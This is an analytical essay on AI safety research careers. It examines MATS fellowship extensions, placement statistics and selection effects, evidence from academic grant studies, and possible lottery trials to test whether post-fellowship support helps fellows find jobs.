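Fellows can also become supervisors. If each supervisor trains two juniors at a time, and half of those juniors become supervisors after three years, the number of supervisors doubles every three years, a growth rate of about 26% a year.

| Years before a junior can supervise | Share who become supervisors | Annual growth in supervisors |
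|---|---|---|
| 3 | Half | 26% |
| 3 | Three-quarters | 36% |
| 2 | Half | 41% |
| 2 | Three-quarters | 58% |

None of these figures allows for supervisors who leave. Applications to MATS were growing by more than 50% a year, so only the fastest of the four cases might keep up. But the number of supervisors only needs to keep pace with the applicants who would make good researchers, and not all of them would. The table also suggests that shortening the time before people can supervise helps more than raising the share who do. An extension might shorten that time if it gave fellows practice in supervising newer ones, but probably not if they only finished a paper.

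Kidd argues that more people would found organisations if the field rewarded it. Researchers usually get more status and pay than founders, and funders have sometimes discouraged young organisations from growing quickly. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations. He also wants incubators to become more prominent, including Constellation's, which Astra fellows can use.

One commenter on his essay argued that anyone who just wants the field to grow should join a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since these can absorb far more people. The commenter also feared that young founders without a strategy would sell training tasks to AI companies, which could speed up AI development. Kidd knew of only two companies selling such tasks, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought improved safety, but the commenter expected many more within a year or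 two because the business had only recently become profitable.

Donors who would rather pay for supervisors directly have to find them, and the MATS interviewees described a shortage even where funding was available. When an organisation hires a senior researcher from another safety group, that group loses a supervisor. The field as a whole gains supervision only when the person hired comes from outside it, or when someone already in it gets more time to supervise. Google DeepMind encourages members of its safety team who value outside research to advise on it, which costs donors very little.

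New teams are expensive. If a senior researcher costs $300,000 a year and two juniors cost $100,000 each, a team of three costs $500,000 a year. MATS's summer 2025 extensions cost an estimated $3.2 million to $6.6 million, which would pay for 6 to 13 such teams for a year. The 12 to 26 juniors on them would have an employer and a supervisor, but the donor would need to provide the same amount again the following year to keep them.

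## Whether support after a fellowship causes later placement

Whether to pay for extensions or new teams depends partly on how many fellows would have found work without an extension. The best-documented placement figure comes from a survey that MATS ran in early and mid-2024 of alumni from its first four programmes, held from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of these alumni, 72 (46%) replied. MATS reports that 78% of the 72 were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

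That 78% combines 35 people who had a job or internship in alignment (49%) and 21 who were doing independent research (29%). MATS doesn't report who was paying the independent researchers. Some were probably living on grants meant to help them get a job later. If they count as placed, a grant leads to placement by definition.

Some of the 78% who were doing alignment work were still looking for something better. Of the 72 respondents, 28 (39%) said they would benefit from job recommendations, although MATS had held a career fair in each of its previous four programmes. Only 16 respondents were outside alignment work, so at least 12 of those 28 were already doing it. One alumnus, who had been applying for safety posts for years, found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". This doesn't show that the career fairs failed, because even more people might have wanted recommendations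 without them.

### The 85 people who did not reply

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them did not reply. Of the 72 who replied, 56 were in alignment work. The true share is therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the other 85 were in alignment work, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but less extreme assumptions also change the result a lot. If half of the 85 were in alignment work, the share is 63%. For jobs and internships alone, the range is 22% to 76%.

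The 78% could be too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to reply, or too low, because people with demanding jobs at frontier labs may ignore surveys. Surveying more people wouldn't solve this. If MATS had ten times as many alumni and 46% of them replied, the true figure could still be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

Looking up where alumni work would be better than surveying them. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to labs, MATS replied that it was separately tracing where each person worked, since this is usually public. MATS has since advertised that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In another announcement for the summer 2026 programme, it applies the 80% only to alumni who graduated before 2025. Leaving out recent graduates is sensible because many would still be in an extension. If the 80% comes from tracing nearly everyone,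 it is much better evidence than the survey. But MATS doesn't explain in either announcement how it got the figure or whether it includes independent researchers, and Constellation's 80% figure for the first Astra cohort has similar gaps.

About half of respondents also told MATS that the programme had improved their research or technical skills in a way that helped them get through hiring rounds, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. Only 8% said it had not contributed to their progress. These answers cover the whole of MATS, including the mentor and the main phase, so they don't show what an extension or a grant added. People are also not very good at knowing what would have happened to them otherwise.

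### How selection alone can produce a gap

An extension could have had no effect on whether fellows found jobs, even if every alumnus replied and those who had an extension were employed much more often than those the programme refused.

Suppose 100 fellows apply for an extension and the programme accepts 80, about MATS's current rate. Seventy-five are strong and have a 90% chance of getting a safety job with or without an extension. The other 25 have a 50% chance. Mentors and reviewers are fairly good at telling them apart, and accept 70 of the strong applicants and 10 of the weaker ones.

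| | Strong | Weaker | Later placed | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70 | 10 | 68 | 85% |
| Refused | 5 | 15 | 12 | 60% |
| All applicants | 75 | 25 | 80 | 80% |

In an invented example where the extension helped nobody, fellows who had one still found work at a rate 25 percentage points higher than those who were turned down. The programme could also truthfully advertise that 80% of its applicants found work. Reviewers don't need to be especially skilled to produce this gap, since in the example they accept 40% of the weaker applicants.

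Selection can also hide a real benefit. Of the 27 MATS fellows who did not continue in spring 2024, 14 had applied unsuccessfully and 13 had never applied. Some of the 13 probably already had a job or a PhD place. If 95% of the 13 and 60% of the 14 found work, the rate for all 27 would be 77%. The rate for fellows who continued, 85%, would be only eight points higher than that, but 25 points higher than the rate for unsuccessful applicants. A useful comparison therefore has to separate fellows who wanted an extension and didn't get one from those who didn't want one.

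The comparison also depends on when placement is counted. Six months after the main phase, a fellow on a twelve-month extension is still on it, while a fellow who left may have had a job for months. At that point, every extended fellow is placed if the extension counts as placement, and hardly any are if it doesn't. Counting two years after the main phase would be fairer to both groups, although some people will have changed jobs for unrelated reasons by then.

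MATS does not seem to have published a comparison of this kind. In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS reports what some extended fellows did next, but nothing about applicants it turned down. Even with that information, adjusting for selection would be hard. A researcher could match fellows by degree and number of papers, but mentors base their endorsements on twelve weeks of watching someone work. If a mentor endorsed only one of two fellows with identical CVs, the mentor probably saw a difference that the CVs don't show.

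### How support could make a real difference

A finished paper is the most obvious benefit. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS reports that for 78%, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but it doesn't say how many chose the weaker answer, "possibly". MATS brought publication forward by at least a month for 24%, according to their responses. One alumnus said that the skills and workshop paper they gained from MATS led directly to a job in alignment.

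An extension also gives a mentor more evidence to use in a reference. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week spends 12 hours with them in the main phase. Half an hour a week over another six months would add 13 hours, and the mentor would see how the fellow copes with less supervision. Employers told MATS that they learn more from this than from publications.

The stipend may also affect placement. When Rocket and colleagues asked winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done that winter without MATS, 21% named a job at a technology company outside alignment. Someone with rent to pay and no savings may take a job like that when a fellowship ends and never return to alignment work. But in the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Six months without pay is much harder than a few weeks with free housing and meals, but some of these people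 could probably have supported themselves for a while. An extension's stipend makes the least difference to them. Programmes could get more out of the same money by asking applicants about their savings, although applicants would soon learn to understate them.

Some of the benefit may have little to do with the stipend. MATS says its research managers can help with applications and publishing. If that help is what gets extended fellows hired, MATS could offer a few months of it to everyone who leaves, at a much lower cost. Extended fellows get the stipend, the paper, the reference and the manager together, so even convincing evidence that the whole package works wouldn't show which part to pay for.

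Support could also make placement less likely. A fellow with a secure stipend may search less hard for a job, or turn down a decent one hoping for a better one after the next paper. One respondent to the 2024 survey thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old machine-learning job instead of doing MATS. Similarly, a fellow who wants an engineering post could improve less from six more months of research than from a job.

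### When grant money arrives late

The closest causal evidence comes from academic science, where many young researchers also depend on temporary grants and funders have kept records for decades. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to a laboratory's staff when its grant money comes late. The grants were R01s, the most common research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and the head of the lab can then apply to renew it.

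Tham and colleagues looked only at grants that the NIH renewed. About a fifth of these had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or longer. Some gaps arose because Congress passed the federal budget late, and others because a lab had to revise and resubmit its application. The researchers used payment records from 33 universities to find out who worked in each lab, and linked those records to tax records that showed whether each person was still working in the United States.

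They then compared how employment changed in labs with a gap and in labs without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups. For example, if labs with late grants had always employed people with slightly worse prospects, that would not affect the result. The method assumes that employment in both groups would have followed the same trend if all the money had arrived on time. Their trends were similar before the grants expired, which makes the assumption more believable.

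In labs with a single R01, a gap raised the share of staff with no job in the United States by 3 percentage points. In similar labs without a gap, this share rose from 4.2% to 12.3% over about six years. The gap raised the share by 6.1 points among graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD), but hardly affected faculty. In labs with more than one R01, a gap made no detectable difference, probably because the head could pay people from another grant. This is also some evidence that late grants are not merely a sign of a badly run lab, since staff in those labs should then have suffered too.

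Many of these people did not come back, and the increase lasted for at least five years. About half of the people behind it, and about 70% of the trainees among them, seem to have left the country. Most also published less afterwards. People who stayed in work in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose labs had no gap.

Wei Yang Tham had earlier studied how the labs themselves reacted. According to IRIS's *Science, interrupted* (2023), labs with a funding gap cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the delay to one year after it, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Universities sometimes offer bridge funding, but lab heads told Tham and colleagues that it was usually too small to avoid losing people. One described a technician who had already started another job by the time the lab's money came through.

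Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. A fellow who applies for a grant on the last day of a fellowship may wait about ten weeks for the money, and gaps of that length were enough to push young scientists out. Funders who want to keep people in the field might therefore do more good by paying sooner than by making each grant longer.

The comparison with fellows is limited. NIH trainees lose a salary they expected to continue, whereas fellows know from the start when theirs will end and can plan for it. The study also treats anyone who takes a job abroad as having no job. An American fellow who moved to London to join the UK AI Security Institute would therefore be counted as jobless, even though a fellowship would consider that placement a success.

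Among staff born outside the United States, the increase was only 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance, possibly because their visas gave them a strong reason to stay at a university. Nearly all of those who stopped working left the country. International fellows in Berkeley have no university post to stay in once the programme stops sponsoring them, so they could be more vulnerable to a gap than foreign staff in NIH labs.

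### People just above and just below the line

Several studies have compared successful and unsuccessful applicants to find out how winning support affects a career. The Dutch research council is unusually well suited to this because it awards grants strictly by score. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers among recent PhDs who had applied for the council's €250,000 early-career grant. Applicants this close in rank should be about equally good, so any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

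| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant also received about €180,000 more in later research funding than those who narrowly missed it. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the grant seems to have helped people's careers without making them measurably more productive.

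Part of the explanation is that the losers were less likely than the winners to enter later competitions, though they weren't more likely to leave academia or move abroad. Losers who did apply again won about 25% of the time, compared with 44% for the earlier winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still won 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have got a mid-career grant instead of 10%, closing about 5 points of the 16-point gap. The rest of the gap may be because reviewers took the first grant as a sign of quality, or because the money gave winners time to write better proposals.

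Both explanations could apply to AI safety. A fellow who is turned down for an extension may conclude that they aren't good enough and stop applying for safety jobs. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would take MATS almost no effort. Employers may also treat an extension as a mark of quality, so extended fellows would get more jobs even if they learned nothing during it.

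RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports a result similar to the Dutch one across several funders and countries, with early winners more likely to get later funding.

American postdoctoral fellowships are closer to a MATS extension, because they pay for a junior researcher's training rather than for a whole project. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* uses NIH records of people who applied between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. An R01 usually means that a scientist runs an independent lab, so it is a reasonable proxy for having a research career. But it usually takes years to get one, while most AI safety programmes care about the next job.

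Other grants have had less effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* finds that publications and citations grew no more for Russian medical researchers who won a grant than for rejected applicants. Combining these results with data from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small apparent benefit. The paper attributes this to the development of young scientists who were already publishing a lot, not to the grants, much as in the invented example above.

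Applicants who narrowly miss funding can even appear to do better than those who narrowly win it. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares NIH applicants just below and just above the funding line. Over the next ten years, both groups published a similar number of papers per person. In the first five years, 16.1% of the narrow losers' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. This is weak evidence for rejecting more applicants, because the comparison covers only scientists who went on to apply for or receive NIH grants. If the less able losers had given up, the rest would look better on average. An alumni survey has the same problem if most of the people who reply are those who stayed in the field.

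There is less evidence for keeping people in training longer. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites research in which longer postdocs were not associated with better academic placement. People who can't find a permanent post also stay longer as postdocs, so this doesn't prove that the extra time was useless. But more funding can coincide with a longer wait for a permanent post. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compares postdocs before and after the NIH's budget doubled. The average time in the latest postdoc rose by about four months in biomedical fields and fell by about two months in other fields. Extensions could also lengthen the wait for a permanent post in AI safety.

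Most of the career effects found in these studies are between about 5 and 10 percentage points, apart from the 16-point gap in later Dutch grants. Support for AI safety fellows could have a larger effect, because the field is young and a single good paper may matter more. But if a programme reports a 25-point gap between the fellows it supported and those it refused, selection probably explains most of it.

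### A lottery for borderline applicants

A lottery would be the most reliable way to find out. A programme would accept its strongest applicants for an extension, refuse the weakest and draw lots among those in the middle. On average, the winners and losers would be equally able, have equally good mentors and face the same job market. A large enough difference in placement two years later would show that the extension had worked, at least for borderline fellows.

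The difficulty is getting enough people. Suppose 80% of the winners and 65% of the losers find work. A trial normally accepts a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two levels of risk, and the middle bracket measures how much placement varies by chance within each group. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the required trial about four times as large.

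MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the cohort at 120 fellows. If 94% apply for an extension and MATS accepts 80% of them, it turns down about 23. A lottery might cover the 30 applicants closest to the acceptance cutoff, with extensions for 15 of them. The table assumes that 80% of the lottery winners are placed and that MATS runs three cohorts of this size a year.

| Placement among losers | People needed in each group | Cohorts | Years |
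|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 80 | 6 | 2 |
| 65% | About 135 | 9 | 3 |
| 70% | About 290 | 20 | Almost 7 |
| 74% | About 770 | 52 | More than 17 |

The last row is for a gap of six points, similar to what Tham and colleagues found for trainees. MATS alone could not detect an effect that small in any reasonable time. Several fellowships would have to agree on what counts as placement, then run lotteries and pool the results.

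People who lose the draw would also look for help elsewhere. Suppose an extension raises placement by 15 points, but half of the losers get a bridge grant that works just as well. The gap between the groups would shrink to 7.5 points, and the trial would need about 500 people in each group to detect it. The trial would then measure the value of an extension compared with the help people can get elsewhere, which is what a programme wants to know when it decides how many extensions to fund.

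Everyone in the lottery would need to agree in advance to let the programme trace them. If only 46% could be found, as in the 2024 survey, MATS would need to start with about 290 people in each group to end up with 135. Even then, the result could be wrong if more winners than losers stayed in touch.

When a programme can't afford to support everyone, reviewers have to choose between borderline applicants anyway, and a small difference in scores isn't obviously fairer than a draw. Some people will still object that it is unfair to leave a fellow's career to chance. Their objection is stronger if the programme has enough money for everyone but refuses some people only for the sake of the trial.

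A programme could avoid this by drawing lots for the length of the extension. Half of the accepted fellows would get six months and half would get twelve. About 90 fellows per cohort could take part instead of 30, so a trial could reach 135 in each group after three cohorts, or about a year of admissions. It would test the effect of the second six months, for which there is the least evidence, but not whether an extension is better than none. The second six months probably have a smaller effect than the extension as a whole, so a trial of this size could easily miss it.

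Placement support would be easier to test. If placement staff can't help everybody at once, they could choose at random whom to help first and count how many people in each group have a job three months later. This would show whether introductions speed up hiring, but not whether those who waited would eventually have found jobs without help.

### Comparisons without a lottery

A programme that doesn't want to draw lots could copy the Dutch study and compare applicants just above and below its acceptance line. This only works if the line is clear. If a mentor's endorsement can get a MATS fellow accepted despite a low review score, the people just above the line will include some whom a mentor especially liked. MATS would have to record the scores and any exceptions. It would also need considerably more people than a lottery would, because only those near the line are useful for the comparison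 and researchers have to adjust for the tendency of people with better scores to have better careers.

It would be worth finding out where the 42 winter 2023–24 fellows who asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for an extension are now, because they all came through the same programme. But the fund supported only 30 and turned down 12, so researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference in placement rates only if it was at least about 44 percentage points. The fund's managers presumably also chose the stronger applicants, who might have found work more often even without the extension.

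The expansion of the MATS extension doesn't show whether extensions cause placement either. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the share of MATS fellows given an extension rose by 20 percentage points. If an extension raises a fellow's chance of placement by 15 points, that expansion would raise the overall placement rate by only 3 points, which changes in the job market could easily hide.

Comparing people by how long they waited for funding may be more promising. The Long-Term Future Fund took much longer to answer some applicants than others, so researchers could use its records to check whether people who got their money late were more likely to leave the field. Like Tham and colleagues, they should include only applicants who eventually got a grant. They would also need to know why an answer was late. If managers had too much to do, the delay had little to do with the applicant, but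 if they were unsure about the application, people who waited longer may have been weaker candidates.

Lightcone Commons' quarterly rounds could provide a cleaner test. A fellow whose programme ends just after a deadline may wait about three months longer for an answer than one whose programme ends just before it, and neither chose the dates. Ambitious fellows could still apply early with unfinished work, so researchers should compare everyone who left before the deadline with everyone who left after it, not just those who applied.

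### When one fellow's job is another's rejection

Even a perfect lottery for extensions could overstate what the field gains, because the winners may take jobs that the losers would otherwise have got. Suppose 30 fellows enter the draw and compete for the same 22 jobs. Without extensions, 11 people in each group of 15 would be hired. With extensions, the winners get 12 jobs and the losers get 10. The trial would record placement rates of 80% and 67%, close to the difference that takes 135 people in each group to detect, but 22 people would be in work either way.

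In practice fellows also compete for jobs with people outside the trial, who would bear part of the loss. Some vacancies would otherwise stay empty, and an extension that makes a fellow good enough to fill one does add a researcher. Programmes could learn how common this is by asking employers, soon after they hire a fellow, whether they would otherwise have hired someone else, kept searching or left the post empty. The answers would be rough guesses, but they would be more informative about the field's gain than a placement rate alone.

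## What happens to fellows who get no extension, grant or job offer

If recent rates hold, about 7 fellows in a MATS cohort of 120 never apply for an extension and about 23 apply without success. Some of these 30 have a job to go to. Boyd Kane, a fellow in the winter 2026 cohort, guesses in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) that 10% to 15% of fellows got an offer during the main phase or shortly after it, or 12 to 18 people in a cohort of 120. Even if all of them were among these 30, at least 12 fellows would have neither an extension nor an offer. If fellows who continued were as likely to have an offer as those who left, the number would be about 26. A few of these will win a grant, start a PhD or return to an employer who kept their post open.

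The other 90 face the same problem six or twelve months later, when their extension ends, and so do people whose bridge grant runs out. Most fellows without an income have therefore probably had some support already.

Surveys are least likely to reach fellows who got no extension, grant or job offer. These fellows also had the shortest contact with the programme. MATS's most detailed published follow-up covers fellows who got an extension.

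### After the spring 2024 extension

In early December 2024, a little over four months after that extension ended on July 25, 18 of the 36 fellows told MATS what they were doing. Eleven (61%) worked full time on AI safety, four (22%) did some work related to it, and three (17%) were unemployed. All 18 had received extra months of research, so their answers show what happens when support ends. Fellows who never got those extra months may well have done worse.

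| Situation in December 2024 | Fellows | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Unemployed | 3 | 17% |
| Job at an established organisation | 1 or 3 | 6% or 17% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |
| Co-founder of a safety organisation | 1 | 6% |

MATS gives two figures for how many of these fellows found jobs. Its summary puts 6% (one person) at technical safety organisations, but further down it reports that about 17% (three people) had found work at established organisations. The table accounts for all 18 fellows only if the number is three. The two people missing from the summary figure may work for employers that don't specialise in safety. One fellow, for instance, had joined a frontier lab in a technical post unrelated to safety. On either figure, more of these fellows were doing independent research than had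 found a job.

MATS counted anyone with a paid position as employed, whether in a company, a university or another programme. It doesn't explain how the six independent researchers were supporting themselves. Several respondents said they were between posts, or doing research while they looked for a permanent job, so more than three people may have lacked a regular income.

Half of the 36 fellows did not reply, so the overall unemployment rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 58%. If those who didn't reply were twice as likely to be unemployed as those who did, the rate would be 25%.

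In an earlier survey, at the end of the extension, almost all the fellows who responded hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS could compare plans with results for only some of them. It found no clear case of a fellow joining a frontier lab as planned, though several had tried and at least one of them was unemployed. Another fellow got a job at a safety organisation as planned, and thought this had "probably only happened because of MATS". Two started or continued a PhD as planned, and one founded Decode Research.

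Four months is a short time for a job search, and some of these fellows may have joined a lab the following spring, but any who needed a salary in August couldn't wait that long.

### Alumni who left after the main phase

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It grouped respondents by the last phase they took part in, so those who left after the main phase can be roughly compared with those who went on to an extension. The table below combines three cohorts, from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25, with numbers calculated from MATS's percentages. It leaves out the summer 2025 cohort, who had only just finished.

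| | Main phase only (27 people) | Extension as well (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Published since MATS | 20 (74%) | 29 (81%) |
| Paper at a leading conference | 11 (41%) | 15 (42%) |
| Received funding after MATS | 13 (48%) | 20 (56%) |

The gap would probably be much bigger if most research stopped when fellows left after the main phase. Some of the 27 had presumably gone on to a PhD or a research job where they could keep publishing. About half had received funding, so a fellow who gets no extension can still get a grant.

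The funding row is hard to compare across the two groups because a grant that paid for the extension may count as funding after MATS. Among summer 2024 alumni who did an extension, 83% reported funding. MATS had stopped listing an outside grant as a condition by the time of the next cohort's extension, and 30% of the alumni who did that extension reported funding.

The bigger problem is that, as MATS warns, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. It advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound. The comparison shows that some people do well without an extension, but it can't show how many do badly.

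The survey also doesn't give a usable unemployment rate. According to the same analysis, every respondent who left after the winter 2024–25 main phase worked at an AI safety organisation, and 80% worked at a frontier lab. These groups clearly overlap, and the analysis doesn't define them in a way that separates them.

### Backup plans, skills and visas

MATS thought the unemployed fellows from spring 2024 often had no backup plan when their first choice fell through. It thought others had struggled to move from a supervised programme into industry, or didn't have enough technical skill or research experience. MATS also acknowledged a shortage of jobs.

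Between 30% and 50% of the fellows who answered the survey at the end of the extension were worried about visas or location. They saw few opportunities outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and some had no research community at home, for example in India. A fellow who can't work in the United States needs a backup plan in another country, where the employers may be different and the fellow's references may carry less weight.

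MATS planned to identify at-risk fellows early, coach everyone on their careers throughout the extension and help them prepare for applications. Because it had few staff, it also suggested that alumni form groups to support one another.

MATS has done some of this. The extension described in its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* now gives fellows more time to find a job. Kane writes that MATS explicitly encourages fellows to look for work during the extension and is happy for them to leave early if they find it. A channel on the programme's Slack also lists vacancies, some hard to find elsewhere. MATS doesn't seem to have published whether it now identifies fellows at risk, whether everyone leaves with a backup plan, or whether fewer fellows are unemployed as a result.

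Fellows who don't get an extension also miss the career coaching offered during it. Alumni suggested that MATS continue mentoring and coaching people after they leave, but MATS wasn't sure this would be worth the cost.

Kane advises people who are new to AI safety not to apply for jobs during the main phase. He argues that applications and interview preparation would take at least a day a week, and that a newcomer would gain more by spending that day earning a good reference from their mentor. This is sound advice for a fellow who then gets an extension, but about one applicant in five doesn't. If hiring takes ten weeks, a fellow who follows the advice and gets no extension will have no salary until at least week 22. Spending a day a week on applications from week six would take about seven days away from research, which seems reasonable for someone without savings who wants some protection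 against that gap.

### A second fellowship

Fellows can also avoid a gap by joining a second programme. To estimate how common this is, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. He reports in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* that 72 of them (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards.

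| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

These rates are probably too low. People who finished recently have had little time to start another programme, and Clay thinks fellows often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. He also estimates that his dataset covers only a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, he found 218 profiles, while the programme counted 446 alumni. One reader suspected that some of the missing people had left AI safety and no longer thought MATS was worth listing, or had become senior enough in the field to leave it off.

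Clay found it inefficient that over a tenth of fellows went on to do another fellowship. Each of them takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer. A second fellowship may also cost about as much as a six-month extension, though it lasts only three months.

Several readers disagreed. One compared repeat fellowships to the internships students do at several companies before graduating. This reader had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had been in MATS before. Another argued that a fellowship is a few months of funding and mentorship for changing careers. Some people need three months of that and others need six, so a second fellowship may be the second half of a normal transition.

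Clay's numbers give some support to the view, held by some readers, that GovAI and MATS are more senior programmes than ERA, Pivotal or Talos. Clay counted 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI and six between ERA and MATS, in either direction. Only eight ERA fellows had done a fellowship beforehand, so at least 11 of these 19 moves were from ERA to GovAI or MATS. Many ERA fellows who did a second fellowship were therefore moving up to a harder programme rather than repeating one at the same level.

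A second fellowship can also help someone whose first mentor was unenthusiastic, because it gives them another mentor and possibly a better reference. It makes less sense for a fellow who already has a good reference and mainly needs an income while applying for jobs. One reader wondered how many people repeat a fellowship mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant. Nobody seems to have counted them, but at the end of the spring 2024 extension a few fellows were considering whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option.

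Fellows who apply for a second fellowship would face plenty of competition. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in summer 2026, and 569 of them (26%) had applied before. The form asked only about earlier applications, not their outcomes, but MATS had probably turned down most of these returning applicants. They did better than first-timers, but a fellow can't count on getting a second fellowship.

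Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide what counted as AI safety, and he asks readers to treat it as rough. If he found half of all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if he found a third, it could be as low as 27%.

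### Capabilities jobs and leaving the field

Some of the other alumni do capabilities work, which means making AI models more powerful. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the report on MATS's 2024 survey, lists three who chose this description. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up incubator and described the work there as good for safety. MATS put the share in capabilities at 1.4%, but this figure leaves out two of the three, who replied too late.

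Later estimates are higher. Clay thought that about 30 people in his dataset, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. A MATS staff member has since estimated that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, then 10% would work in capabilities.

It is unclear how many of them would have chosen safety work if they could have afforded to wait. Kane suspects that MATS designed its extension partly to stop fellows from taking the first well-paid capabilities job they find because they need to pay rent. But people also take jobs on pretraining teams because they want them, and a fellow who wanted to work at Anthropic all along may have needed no support.

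Few former fellows seem to have written about running out of money. The closest account is an older one by an independent researcher. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, with funding for nine months in 2019 and early 2020. When later grant applications failed, the author considered spending three months learning machine-learning skills and then looking for engineering jobs that might lead back to alignment. But the pandemic had just begun, and the author took a software job as soon as possible rather than risk going without an income.

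A first year can go wrong because the research doesn't suit the fellow, as well as because the money runs out. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a software engineer who had been through MATS recalls spending a lot of time there on mathematics, because the people around them wanted to solve the whole alignment problem. The engineer later concluded that this kind of theory had never been their strength. They might have planned quite differently had they known earlier that at least one lab took evaluations seriously. Another six months of funding for the same research could have prolonged the mistake.

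*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) describes a year of failed job applications by a career changer who hadn't been a fellow. The author, a former software developer in Canada, had taken a master's degree in international affairs that ended with a government internship, in order to work on AI policy. They applied for every government post that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation with vacancies that was connected to the *International AI Safety Report*. They got no interviews, even though officials and researchers kept telling them how well qualified they sounded. After a year, the author had fallen behind on new research, lost motivation and given up.

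Encouragement like this can keep people applying longer than they should, especially when employers don't explain their decisions. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, seven people ask for better feedback, because rejected candidates often can't tell whether they lacked a skill, explained themselves badly or applied at the wrong time. At least one organisation has tried giving general feedback to everyone it rejected at the same stage.

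Some people get unstuck by taking whatever is available. *Retrospective* is a first-person account by a former contractor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose project ended in September. They then spent about three months alone trying to decide which research was worth doing, got less and less done, and became too embarrassed to talk to anyone. Eventually they applied to anything that would improve their practical skills. A month of engineering training with ARENA, a course held at LISA's London office, gave them a research idea and people to discuss it with. They then led two projects at SPAR, and during the second, the following summer, they got a job in AI security at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Finding this job, which was outside the usual safety organisations, took most of a year.

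Established researchers also lose research time to grant and job applications. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for just over a month after MIRI closed his team. Discussions about the closure, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He still had no funding, but decided to mostly stop worrying about it so he could do some research again. A recent fellow with no reputation would find it harder to set that worry aside.

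### Who can afford to wait

If the three unemployed fellows from spring 2024 hadn't worked since July, they had gone about 19 weeks without a job. At $800 a week, those weeks would cost $15,200, or about 80% of the current MATS stipend before tax. People who couldn't afford this would have taken some other job by December and dropped out of the unemployment figure. A low unemployment rate could therefore mean that fellows are finding safety work, or that they can't afford to keep looking for it.

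How long fellows can wait depends on their living costs as well as their stipend. Suppose a fellow saves half the stipend and leaves with $9,600. That lasts 24 weeks for someone who can live on $400 a week, perhaps by living with their parents, and 12 weeks for someone who spends $800. A fellow who supports a family on $1,600 a week has six weeks, which is probably not enough to get through one hiring process.

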